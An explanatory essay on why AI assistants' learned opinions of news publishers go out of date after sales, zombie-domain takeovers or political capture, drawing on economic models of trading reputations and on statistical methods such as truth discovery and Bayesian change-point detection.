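# How AI assistants should calibrate trust in sources whose reputations are out of date

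## How an assistant forms an opinion of a source, and how that opinion goes out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and summarising what they find, so they need some view of which publishers to trust. Much of that view comes from training, when the underlying model processed a vast amount of text, including newspapers, journals, agency reports and what other people wrote about them. The model's view stays fixed after training ends, even though publishers keep changing.

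Suppose a trusted small-town newspaper closes, and a stranger acquires its web address and starts posting articles there. (*AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* (Haas, 2024) describes a similar case, in which scammers ran AI-written stories under the name of the Ashland Daily Tidings, which had stopped publishing in 2021.) A resident asks an assistant whether the local school levy passed, and the search returns a new article from the old address. The assistant's training data included years of the real paper's reporting and quite possibly nothing about the stranger, so the assistant may well trust the article because of the old paper's reputation and repeat its claims.

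The source's good reputation is part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) rather than read while answering. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. To cover later events, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model along with the question.

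RAG works fairly well for supplying missing news but much less well for updating reputations, because a search about a school levy returns articles about the levy and nothing about who now owns the sites that carry them. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, notes that even models with search can fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. Whether a newspaper is still the same organisation is one of these questions, and usually nobody has asked the assistant to check.

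Source credibility is how likely a claim is to be true given who published it, which is separate from how plausible the claim is in itself. A report that a council raised water rates by 4% is plausible whoever prints it, but a report that the mayor resigned overnight is less plausible, so the publisher's credibility matters more. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, so claims held at 80% confidence should be true 80% of the time. An out-of-date opinion of a source ruins calibration. Suppose an assistant gives a newspaper's claims 90% confidence, which was correct for the old staff, but only 60% of what the new operator posts is true. Out of a hundred claims, forty will be false instead of the ten that the assistant's confidence implies, even if it understands every article correctly.

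### Where the opinion enters an answer

A search might return twenty results, of which the assistant opens four. That choice is the first of two points at which a publisher's name can matter. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models items with the same content under different publishers' names. Several models consistently favoured some names over others, a tendency known as a source preference, and web addresses often had the same effect. This is the harder of the two points for a user to inspect, because the finished answer cites only the pages the assistant used.

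The publisher's name matters again once the model has the documents and they contradict each other or its memory, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. If the levy passed according to one page and failed according to another, the model needs some way to choose between them. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested models that read screenshots, putting different mastheads on the same articles and varying how well each article cited its evidence. In five of seven models, the masthead affected the credibility judgment more than the evidence did. This result is only suggestive for the levy case, because Liao and Cao asked the models whether the page was a credible news source, not which of two pages was right. A publisher's name is a fairly reasonable basis for judging whether a source is credible.

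Relying on a source's name is generally reasonable. Nobody can verify every claim from scratch, and the model that Liao and Cao examined most closely ranked outlets much as professional raters did. Liao and Cao consider most of this learned judgment warranted, but it has no date attached.

### The announced cutoff and the effective one

Developers announce a knowledge cutoff for the model as a whole. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's documentation gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, those dates are roughly half a year old, which seems manageable. Both models should know about an outlet sold in 2024, well before either cutoff.

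An assistant's opinion of a source may be older than its announced training cutoff. That date describes the newest text in the training data, and most of the text on a given subject can be much older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Dated Data*, which distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular resource. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of that resource that the model matches most closely.

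The researchers collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on each month's copies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is low for text close to what the model saw often in training. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff. For RedPajamas, an open model whose makers had included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, the effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

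Because the training data was open, Cheng and colleagues could examine it, and they found two reasons for this. First, much of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a snapshot taken in 2023 contains plenty of text written years earlier. Second, developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters miss copies with trivial differences, such as spacing or citation numbers, so many copies of old versions remain while the newest version may appear only once. In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were older than the 2023 edition. Another team had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their model still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 because other websites had copied it.

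Models trained on a collection called the Pile were an exception. Their effective cutoff for Wikipedia matched the reported date, March 2020, quite closely, and the Pile's creators had deliberately included that edition three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies, the effective cutoff was earlier, which showed that including the latest edition only once was not enough.

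Cheng and colleagues also ran the test on New York Times articles, and there the effective cutoff matched the stated one. That makes sense, since a news article appears once and doesn't change, while an encyclopedia page goes through many versions. A publisher's reputation seems closer to the encyclopedia page. A century-old newspaper that is sold has thousands of citations, prize announcements and "according to" lines from before the sale, while the sale itself may get a handful of stories in the trade press. A model could have those stories in its training data and still, on balance, reflect the view from before the sale. This is an inference, since Cheng and colleagues measured encyclopedia text in models that are small by current standards and did not test opinions of publishers. But the same effect requires only that old text outnumber new text, which is surely true for most established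 outlets.

More recent models show a related pattern. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713, around seven for each week. The same language model scored other models' answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and almost nothing afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as January 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at March 2025, so its knowledge began to thin about two years before either date. Some of that drop may be caution rather than ignorance, because the model declined to answer nearly half the questions from the middle period. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023,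 although its declared cutoff is July 2024.

Not every model has this gap. Grok-4's performance held up until late 2024, close to the cutoff given by its developer, xAI. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help, though. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page now gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a separate date for the end of the training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable date and July 2025 as the end of the data. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Publishing both dates is more candid than publishing one, but the reliable date is still an average over everything the model knows, and its knowledge of a regional newspaper that few people write about could be much further out of date. Consulting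 a second assistant may not help much. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences tended to rank the same sources alike, possibly because they learned from much the same web pages.

### Five ways a reputation goes stale

A source's change point is the point at which its true reliability shifts, so that its earlier record is no longer a guide. Some change points are easy to date and others are spread over years, depending on what happened to the source.

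In the familiar case, a paper's reputation goes out of date because a new owner cuts its staff. Haas describes a cycle in Oregon in which a new owner buys a local paper every few years and journalists lose their jobs shortly afterwards. Carpenter Media Group, for instance, promised "high quality, community focused journalism" while buying up papers across the Northwest, then laid off reporters and editors at many of them. The papers keep their names and addresses but have fewer people to check things. A sale leaves a record that someone can look up, but a paper can also get worse without being sold. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the journalist Judd Legum counted more than 17,000 gambling articles in under five years on the sites of Advance Local, which owns The Oregonian, The Star-Ledger and other award-winning papers. An assistant that checked only for a change of owner could miss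 this. Legum's count doesn't show that the same papers' council reporting got worse, so a single score for the whole site, high or low, would be a poor summary.

The case is clearer when someone reuses an abandoned web address. A zombie site is the address of a defunct or sold publication that someone else has registered after it lapsed and filled with cheap content under the old name. Alaska Public Media (2024) reported a closely related case, in which an unknown operator ran a site under the name of The Tundra Drums, a newspaper founded in Bethel. The operator had registered the domain through a proxy that hid the owner's identity, and the site's Facebook page advertised it as "Alaska's trusted news source since 1974". In such cases one source has ended and an unrelated one has begun, rather than a single source declining, so the old record is no evidence about the new site. A related problem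 is lookalike sites, which are new sites with no history of their own, built to resemble an established kind of outlet, such as a local newspaper. Some of them also borrow a name. The California Courier, a political news site, uses the name of an established paper without disclosing its apparent Republican ties, according to an article by Colin Lecher of The Markup that Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) carried.

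Political capture is harder to judge. It is a form of brand capture, in which a publication keeps its name while new owners or controllers change its purpose or standards, and it can happen to a statistics office or a health agency as easily as to a broadcaster. The change may affect only the subjects the new controllers care about, while weather reports and football results stay as accurate as before. It is also nearly always disputed. In January 2026 the same Nieman Lab digest linked to a report in the newsletter Status that CBS News staff felt "deep embarrassment, coupled with growing alarm" under new leadership. That report is a reason to re-examine the output, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and people who welcome the new direction would interpret the alarm as resistance to it.

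An institution may also change its name but otherwise carry on much as before. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its Transparency Hub. A model trained before the change has an opinion linked only to the old name. How much that matters depends on whether the model connects the two names, which models do inconsistently. One small model that Khan and colleagues tested preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X.

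An assistant is probably most likely to miss a change when a source has improved. A tabloid may hire a standards editor, or a weak journal may start reviewing papers properly. Reporters cover scandals and takeovers, but they have little to write about when a newspaper issues fewer corrections for three years. Old criticism stays online and people keep copying it, so the imbalance between old and new text is likely to be worse than after a sale.

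### Two opposite errors

An assistant with outdated opinions can trust a source that has declined or distrust one that has recovered or never changed. Trying to avoid the first error can easily lead to the second. For example, an assistant that assumes a newspaper's quality collapses whenever its owner changes will underrate newspapers whose buyers kept the staff and the standards.

Suppose a hundred outlets deserved a high rating at the assistant's training cutoff, and five have since become unreliable. Keeping all the ratings leaves five wrong, while lowering them all makes ninety-five wrong. But the five are not a random sample. People who take over abandoned sites and fill them with new content want names that are still trusted, so the failures may be concentrated among the outlets the assistant trusts most, where someone is profiting from that trust.

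An assistant can make both errors in a single choice. Bert Etling, a former editor of the Ashland paper, now runs the local news site Ashland.news, and Haas reports that the revived Tidings site reworked Ashland.news stories. An assistant that relied on its memory of the Tidings name would choose the reworked stories over the originals.

Misplaced distrust is also harder to detect than misplaced trust. Trusting a source that has declined tends to produce a false statement, which someone can catch, but when an assistant leaves out a sound source, the user never learns that a better article existed. Distrust may also be harder to undo. When Liao and Cao intervened directly on one model's internal representation of credibility, they lowered its rating of The New York Times by more than twice as much as they raised its rating of the National Enquirer. This is weak evidence, because adjusting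 a model's internals is very different from showing it that a newspaper has improved.

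## What economic theory predicts when a trusted name is sold

Economists have modeled the sale of trusted names since about 1990, mostly with doctors, repair shops and similar businesses in mind. They study how far one owner's record is evidence about the next owner, which is much the same question an assistant faces when a newspaper is sold.

In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) treat a reputation as what buyers believe about a seller's skill and behaviour, which they cannot observe directly. A chef may or may not have talent (economists call this a hidden type), and a talented chef may still buy cheap ingredients (a hidden action). A newspaper's new owner raises both worries, since the owner may not know how to run a newsroom, or may know how but decide not to pay for one.

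### When customers cannot see the sale

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) presents the best-known model. In it, some sellers are good and others bad, and customers can't tell which. A firm's only asset is its name, which carries its record. Customers see the record but not whether the name has a new owner.

That last assumption is enough to create a market for names. If nobody traded names, a name with a success behind it would belong to the seller who had earned it, so customers would pay more for it than for an unknown name. A retiring seller has no further use for the name, and a newcomer could collect the higher price by adopting it, so both would gain from a sale. Customers wouldn't react because they wouldn't notice the sale. Names are therefore traded in every equilibrium (a state in which nobody would gain by acting differently and customers' beliefs are right on average).

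A small example, based on the set-up of a follow-up paper, *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001), shows how selling a name affects its value as evidence. In the first year there are 100 older sellers about to retire and 100 younger ones, and half of each group is good. Good sellers succeed 80% of the time and bad sellers always fail, so each group ends the year with 40 successful names, all earned by good sellers. The younger sellers keep their names, and the older ones sell theirs to the next year's 100 newcomers. We can assume that good and bad newcomers buy at the same rate, so 20 names go to good newcomers and 20 to bad ones. Anyone who failed starts again under a new name, which is free.

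In the second year, customers see 80 successful names. Good sellers hold all 40 of the names that stayed with their owners and 20 of the 40 that changed hands, so a successful name now has a 75% chance of belonging to a good seller. Good sellers hold only 40 of the 120 new names. If a successful job is worth $300 to a customer, the customer will pay $180 to a seller with a successful name and $80 to one with a new name, so the price of a successful name is $100.

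A successful name would prove that its seller was good if names couldn't be traded. Because they can be, customers have to discount every successful name a little, including those that never changed hands, since they can't tell which ones did. Half the newcomers who bought names are good, the same share as among newcomers in general, so the old record is uninformative about them rather than a bad sign. New names are less trustworthy than bought ones, because some belong to sellers who failed under earlier names. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives the same penalty on new names whenever changing a name is cheap. An honest newcomer, such as a local news site founded by a laid-off editor, would start out under that suspicion.

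The even split between good and bad buyers was an assumption. In the two-year version, a name costs what it will earn, so good and bad newcomers are equally willing to buy, and good ones could have bought all 40. Tadelis proved that over an infinite horizon, there is no equilibrium in which only good newcomers buy good names. If there were, customers would trust those names completely and pay a lot for work sold under them. A bad newcomer would then have more to gain from buying one, because a good newcomer will probably soon earn a successful name through good work and a bad one won't. The proof doesn't imply that most buyers are bad.

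The trade in names can deceive customers, but it can also do some good. In the follow-up model, Tadelis found that owners near retirement have as much reason to work hard as young ones, because they can sell a good name, and that society can be worse off if customers can see the trades. A newspaper owner who hopes to sell has a similar reason to keep standards up until the sale. By contrast, Filipovich (2000) showed in several related models that trade in names doesn't improve what customers get and can make it worse.

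### When customers can see the sale

Sales of established newspapers are usually public, so the assumption of hidden ownership often fails. *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) asks whether a reputation can still pass to a buyer when customers can see the change of owner. Its example is a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Patients notice the new doctor but don't know what the doctor paid, and they learn how good the doctor is after one treatment. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees, and they leave a bad doctor quickly because other practices are keen to have them.

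Here is an example with invented numbers fitted to their formulas. Suppose every practice has 1,000 patients, and private patients make up half of them at a good doctor's practice but only a tenth at a bad doctor's. If each private patient brings in €100 a year more than other patients, the good doctor's practice earns an extra €40,000 a year. A bad doctor who buys it collects that €40,000 once before the private patients leave, while a good doctor who buys it keeps them. The good doctor could instead take over a bad practice for free and build it up, but the private share would grow slowly. If a fifth of patients left the market each year, it would rise from 10% to 18% after one year and 24% after two.

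The good doctor is therefore willing to pay more. If a fifth of doctors retire each year and the practice costs €50,000, a bad doctor who buys it gets €40,000 in the first year and a one-in-five chance of retiring and reselling at €50,000 before the patients find out. That chance is worth €10,000, so the bad doctor only breaks even. The good doctor comes out ahead at the same price and so gets the practice.

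In the model, patients who know nothing about the new doctor are still right to stay after the sale, because the price of the practice has already deterred bad doctors from buying it. Real patients seem to be more wary. Hakenes and Peitz cite a guide for practitioners by Eckhard Klapp, according to which an average of 30% of privately insured patients switch after a change of owner. They suggest that differences in taste could explain this, for instance because the new doctor is a different age, but doubts about quality would presumably explain it just as well.

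*Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about names in general. Customers continue to trust a reputed name even when they see it change hands. Competent firms can buy valuable names to distinguish themselves from incompetent firms, which reveal their incompetence by using worthless ones. In such an equilibrium, buying a good name is, if anything, mild evidence that the buyer is competent.

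Distrust can also be a reasonable response to a sale. In the model of the doctors, patients know only their own doctor's quality. Hakenes and Peitz point out that if reputations were public, patients could also settle on the belief that bad doctors always take over good practices. They consider this counter-intuitive and set up their model to exclude it, but a newspaper's reputation is public. If readers and assistants trusted every newspaper less after a sale, they could help cause the decline they expect, because a conscientious buyer would get little for the money and might not bid, which would leave the name to someone with worse plans.

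### Keeping a name good or using it up

Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who buys the best names. In their model, competent firms can choose high or low effort, while inept firms can only make a low effort. Customers see results that depend partly on luck. When a firm leaves the market, newcomers compete to buy its reputation. A competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and try to build it up. An inept newcomer does better buying either a high reputation, which it then depletes, or a low one.

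Suppose competent firms get good results 80% of the time and inept ones 40%. If customers think a firm is 50% likely to be competent, one good result raises that to 67%. If they already think it is 95% likely, a good result raises it only to 97%, so a competent owner gains little by proving itself. An inept owner can benefit from the same name for some time, because one bad result still leaves customers 86% confident that the firm is competent, and it takes three in a row to bring their confidence below 50%.

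So a highly trusted name attracts competent buyers in Deb's model and inept ones in Mailath and Samuelson's. Much of the difference comes from what customers can observe. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, customers don't see the change of owner and learn about quality only gradually, whereas the German patients see the new doctor and find out after a single visit if the doctor is bad. How much to lower trust in a name after a sale therefore depends on whether customers can see that the owner has changed, and on whether the buyer makes more money by maintaining the name's reputation or by using it up.

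In Cabral's simple comparison, a seller can either keep paying for quality and keep earning, or stop paying, collect one more period's revenue at the old price and lose its customers for good. Suppose a newspaper has $10 million a year in revenue, its newsroom costs $6 million a year, and its owner values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Keeping the newsroom yields $4 million a year, worth $40 million today. Replacing it with nearly free material yields $10 million if readers leave after a year, so the owner keeps the newsroom.

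But readers may take longer than a year to notice. If they take four years, closing the newsroom is worth about $34 million, and if they take five, about $41 million, which makes using up the name more profitable. An assistant with an outdated opinion of the paper adds to this delay, because it can keep sending people there after regular readers have given up on it.

The kind of evidence customers see also matters. In the MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn mainly from breakdowns, which expose low quality, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing because it has so much to lose. If they learn mainly from breakthroughs, which reveal high quality, such a firm stops investing until its reputation has fallen far enough to be worth rebuilding.

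News has some of both. Fabricated quotations are a breakdown, and the fear of being caught gives a respected paper a strong reason to check its stories. But when a paper stops sending reporters to council meetings, there is no false story to expose, so the threat of scandal probably protects accuracy better than it protects coverage.

### How well this fits publishing

The optimistic models assume that customers come back. A bad doctor suffers because private patients leave, and a newspaper that lives on subscriptions is in a similar position. A site that lives on advertising and search traffic may not be. If a reader arrives from a search engine, looks at one page with its advertisements and never returns, disappointing that reader costs the owner almost nothing as long as the search engine keeps sending others. The risk for the owner is that the search engine, or an AI assistant, will stop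 treating the site as reliable. An assistant that never updates its assessment of a site removes the penalty that is supposed to deter bad buyers.

Hakenes and Peitz discuss a version of this problem among doctors. Fees depend on the number of visits and tests, so a bad doctor who needs more of them to reach a diagnosis can earn more in the short term. Bad doctors then bid more for good practices, which makes it harder for a reputation to survive the sale. A publisher paid per page view has a similar incentive to replace a few expensive articles with many cheap ones.

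Readers are also less able than the patients in the model to recognise poor quality. Someone who reads a false report that a school levy passed may never learn it was wrong. According to Hakenes and Peitz, their results still hold when customers may miss poor quality, and so leave a bad owner gradually instead of at once, but only if the chance of detection is high enough. That condition seems reasonable for football scores but not for investigations into a company's accounts.

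The optimistic models also rely on the price of a name to keep bad buyers out. But a lapsed web address can cost very little to register, and buyers of defunct sites often conceal who they are, so neither the price nor customers' vigilance offers much protection. The models fit an announced sale to a company that depends on subscribers much better. Even then, a high price is ambiguous, because the buyer of a newspaper may be paying for its building or printing presses. Only the amount paid for readers' loyalty suggests that the buyer means to keep that loyalty, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that was.

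All of these models also assume that buyers want profit. Someone who buys a newspaper for political influence may be willing to lose money on it, and could outbid any commercial publisher for the most trusted names. Losing some readers might not deter such an owner, as long as enough of the others kept believing what they read.

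## How far and how fast trust should move: the mathematics of a source that can change

The economic models help an assistant judge whether a sale should worry it, but they don't settle how far its trust should fall or how many errors it should see before that happens. These statistical questions are hard because an assistant rarely knows for certain which articles are true, so it has to judge the sources and their claims at the same time.

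### Judging sources and claims together

Truth discovery methods estimate both how reliable sources are and which of their claims are true. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, a source gets a high weight if it often provides true information, and information counts as true if sources with high weights support it. Because these two judgments depend on each other, the methods usually start with a guess at the weights, work out the most likely answers, reweight each source by how well it matches those answers, and repeat until little changes.

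The survey gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them list Kenya for Barack Obama, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. For four of the other five politicians, there is a majority answer. The source that lists Hawaii for Obama matches all four, while the other two sources match three and one. Truth discovery therefore gives the first source more weight and chooses Hawaii.

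Agreement between sources is poor evidence of accuracy when they copy each other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others have copied a third, including its mistakes, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Weighting the sources by accuracy makes the results worse, because the copied source and one of its copiers agree with the majority that copying created and so appear the most accurate.

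Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the true answer but rarely on the same false one. Suppose sources get 20% of answers wrong, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. Under the formulas in the paper, two independent sources would give the same wrong answer to 0.4% of questions, while a copier and its original would do so for about 16%. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

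An assistant that finds the same levy result on three sites has three confirmations only if three people looked into it separately. The revived Ashland Daily Tidings site reworked a competitor's stories, so its report would not have counted as another confirmation.

### When the facts change too

The same three researchers extended the method to facts that change over time in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009). They score each source on three measures. Coverage is the share of real changes the source records. Exactness is how rarely it posts a wrong value when it has the chance to. Freshness is how quickly it records the changes it catches.

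The researchers collected Manhattan restaurant listings from 12 websites every week for about two months. The New York Times listings scored 0.98 for exactness but 0.38 for freshness, and still included 75 restaurants that had closed. Time Out scored 0.64 for freshness and listed 45 closed restaurants. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between a site that makes mistakes and one that is slow to update. This difference matters for a newspaper that has lost half its reporters, because its coverage and freshness may well fall long before its exactness does.

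Watching sources over time also makes it easier to spot copying. A site that always follows another might just be slow, so Dong and colleagues look for shared mistakes and for updates that were already out of date when the site made them. One site, FoodBuzz, added restaurants after they had closed. Their method estimates the probability that each update came from each other source, and then

P(update is independent) = product, over the other sources, of (1 − P(copied from that source))

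If a report has an 80% chance of being copied from one site and a 50% chance of being copied from another, the probability that it is independent is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so it should count for very little as confirmation.

To test the method, the researchers telephoned all 467 restaurants that at least one site had dropped, and found that 280 had closed. Assuming that every dropped restaurant had closed would have been right 60% of the time. Waiting until two sites had dropped a restaurant would have caught only 34% of the closures. When the full method marked a restaurant as closed, it was right 86% of the time, and it caught 87% of the closures. A version that ignored copying did nearly as well (83% and 88%), so most of the improvement came from measuring the quality of the sources.

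This method allows for changes in the facts and in whether a source copies others, but it gives each source one set of quality scores for the whole period. That is reasonable for restaurant listings over two months but not for a newspaper over ten years. Yang, Bai and Liu (2019), in *Dynamic Source Weight Computation for Truth Inference over Data Streams*, criticise fast methods for continuous data on similar grounds. Those methods assume that a source's weight settles over time, and they become inaccurate because real weights keep changing.

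### Three rules for updating a score

Suppose an assistant has checked 100 articles from a newspaper and found 95 accurate. It then checks ten new ones and finds four false. How reliable is the newspaper now?

The simplest rule is a running average. In *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which was designed for online marketplaces, the formula is

expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

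where r is the number of good results and s the number of bad ones. The rule takes its name from the Beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each possible level of reliability is, given the counts. The extra 1 and 2 mean that a source with no record starts at 50%. The newspaper scores 96/102, or 94%, before the new articles and 102/112, or 91%, after them. (The plain share, 101 out of 110, is 92%.) The hundred old articles swamp the ten new ones. If the newspaper went on getting only 60% of its articles right, it would take 72 new checks to bring the score down to 80%.

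Jøsang and Ismail also offer a version that gradually forgets. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both old counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

r(new) = λ × r(old) + 1 if the article was right, or + 0 if it was false

and the reverse for s. With λ = 1 nothing is forgotten, and with λ = 0 only the latest article counts. Systems that give less weight to articles from earlier years apply much the same idea. With λ = 0.9, the newspaper's score falls to about 69% if the four errors are spread evenly among the ten articles. It is 75% if the errors came first and 62% if they came last.

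That is a much quicker response, but the rule discounts a good record just as quickly. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never add up to more than 10, so the score is never more certain than one based on ten articles. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) puts this limit at eight. A newspaper that had never made a mistake would score at most 92%. One that was steadily right 95% of the time would score about 88%, and a single error would lower that to 80%.

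ElSalamouny and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated source that switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. Forgetting helped only when the source switched fairly rarely. If it switched most of the time, its latest results were a poor guide to the next one, and the long-run average did better. When the source was very stable, the error depended heavily on the choice of λ. A newspaper is probably very stable in this sense, since it may publish thousands of articles between real changes. The researchers also found no good method in the literature for choosing λ. A fixed λ also discards evidence at the same rate whether the source has been stable for a decade or was taken over last month.

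A change-point model avoids this by estimating whether a change has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep track of the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. With each new observation, the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability that it drops is the hazard, H. For each possible run length n, the model calculates

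P(run grows to n + 1) ∝ P(run was n) × P(new result | run of n) × (1 − H)

and for a reset it adds up the corresponding terms:

P(run drops to 0) ∝ sum over n of P(run was n) × P(new result | run of n) × H

It then scales the results to add up to 1, and predicts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths, weighted by their probability. An old record therefore keeps nearly all its weight as long as a change seems unlikely, and loses nearly all of it once a change seems certain.

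Adams and MacKay tried the model on three years of daily returns from the Dow Jones stock index, with a constant hazard of one change in 250 trading days. The hazard can also vary over time. An assistant that reads about the sale of a newspaper could raise the hazard for the date of the sale, which would let it use the news without assuming that the newspaper has got worse.

### Working the example through

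A simplified version of the change-point model is enough for the newspaper. Assume that it is either still sound, and right 95% of the time, or had decayed before the ten new articles, and is now right 60% of the time. A false article is eight times as likely from a decayed source (40% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of decay by 8. A true article multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. This gives

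new odds of decay = old odds × 8^(false articles) × 0.63^(true articles)

Four false articles and six true ones multiply the odds that the source has decayed by about 260. If the assistant had no reason for suspicion and put the chance of decay at 1%, the odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 2.6 to 1 in favour, a probability of 72%. The expected reliability of the next article is then 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 95%, or about 70%.

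Now suppose the assistant knew about a sale and had put the chance of decay at 30%. The same ten articles raise that chance to 99%, and expected reliability is then about 60%. The table compares the rules, with errors spread evenly for the forgetting rule.

| Rule | Before the new articles | If the first new article is false | After all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 94% | 93% | 91% |
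| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 88% | 80% | 69% |
| Change point, no news of a sale | 95% | 92% | 70% |
| Change point, known sale | 84% | 68% | 60% |

News of the sale has a fairly modest effect by itself. The assistant still thinks the newspaper is more likely sound than not, and expects 84% of its articles to be right. The sale matters more when the first error appears, which lowers the expected accuracy by about 17 points if the assistant knows of the sale and by only about two otherwise. True articles also change the estimate more after a known sale. If all ten had been true, the chance of decay would have fallen from 30% to less than 1%, and the newspaper would have regained its old rating. An assistant that simply marked down every newspaper with a new owner could not correct itself this way.

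People seem to make a similar distinction. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment on prediction. When the task involved lasting changes, participants learned more from a result the more it surprised them, but they learned less from surprising results when the task involved one-off outliers. A newspaper that falls for a hoax may have made a one-off mistake, but if it was recently sold, that is a reason to take the possibility of a lasting change more seriously.

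The starting probability should depend on what happened. If a stranger has registered a lapsed web address, the probability is close to 100%, and the assistant should treat the site like any unknown site. It should be much lower after a sale to a company that keeps the editor and most of the staff. The 30% in the example is invented, and a real system would need evidence on how often outlets decline after different kinds of sale.

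The same approach works for a source that has improved, but more slowly. Suppose a tabloid was right 60% of the time and may now be right 95% of the time. Each true article multiplies the odds that it has improved by only 1.58, because even a poor source gets most things right. If the starting probability of a change is 1%, it takes ten true articles in a row to raise the probability of improvement to 50%, while three false articles in a row raise the probability that a sound newspaper has declined to 84%. Even a rational assistant would therefore be slower to notice a recovery than a decline, unless it had other evidence, such as news that the tabloid had hired a standards editor.

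### Where the sums fail

The calculation treats 95% as the newspaper's exact former reliability, but a hundred articles can't establish an exact figure. The true figure might have been 92%, which would make four errors in ten less surprising. Allowing for this uncertainty lowers the chance of decay from 72% to about 45% when there is no news of a sale, but after a known sale it is still 97%. The four errors are therefore weaker evidence, and knowing about the sale matters more.

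An assistant may also never get as many as ten checked articles. To check a report on a school levy, someone has to find the official count, and nobody does that kind of checking for most local stories. The articles people check are often those that already looked wrong. Four false articles out of ten would be unremarkable if readers had complained about all ten, though the same result in a random sample would be alarming.

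Errors also tend to come in groups, but the formula assumes that they are independent. Dong and colleagues make a similar assumption about each source's updates to simplify calculation. If all four false articles repeated one mistaken police statement, they would count as a single error. One false article and six true ones multiply the odds of decay by about 0.5, so the evidence would slightly favour the newspaper, and after a known sale the chance of decay would fall from 30% to 18%.

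The new owner of a captured broadcaster may interfere only with political stories. If an assistant keeps one count for all topics, ten correct football reports would wrongly raise its trust in the political coverage. It could keep a separate count for each topic, but each would include even fewer checked articles. It could also let the counts influence each other a little, but it would then have to judge how far trouble in one part of a newsroom spreads to the rest.

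The hardest case is a new owner who behaves well at first. The model assumes that any decay began before the ten articles, so a new owner could publish accurate stories for a few months, recover the old rating and then lower the standards. Jøsang and Ismail describe an attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, in which two of the three fraudsters had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. One response is to keep the hazard high for a year or two after a change of ownership, instead of raising it only on the day, so that a few months of accurate stories aren't enough to restore the old rating. This would be a little unfair to honest owners, but their good work would still raise the score.

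### Whether language models update like this

In principle, transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's assistants, can do these calculations. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that a transformer can approximate the ideal average over possible change points in a simple prediction problem. The paper's construction needs one attention head (a component that picks out relevant parts of the text) for each possible date of the change, so one head is enough when the date is known. That seems encouraging for announced sales, but a trained assistant may not do what the proof shows a network could do.

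There is some evidence that models respond sensibly to a sudden change in plain numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model read a thousand numbers scattered around 300, and then the numbers jumped to around 700. Its average prediction soon moved to the new level, and its predictions were more spread out for a while, as they should be after such a change.

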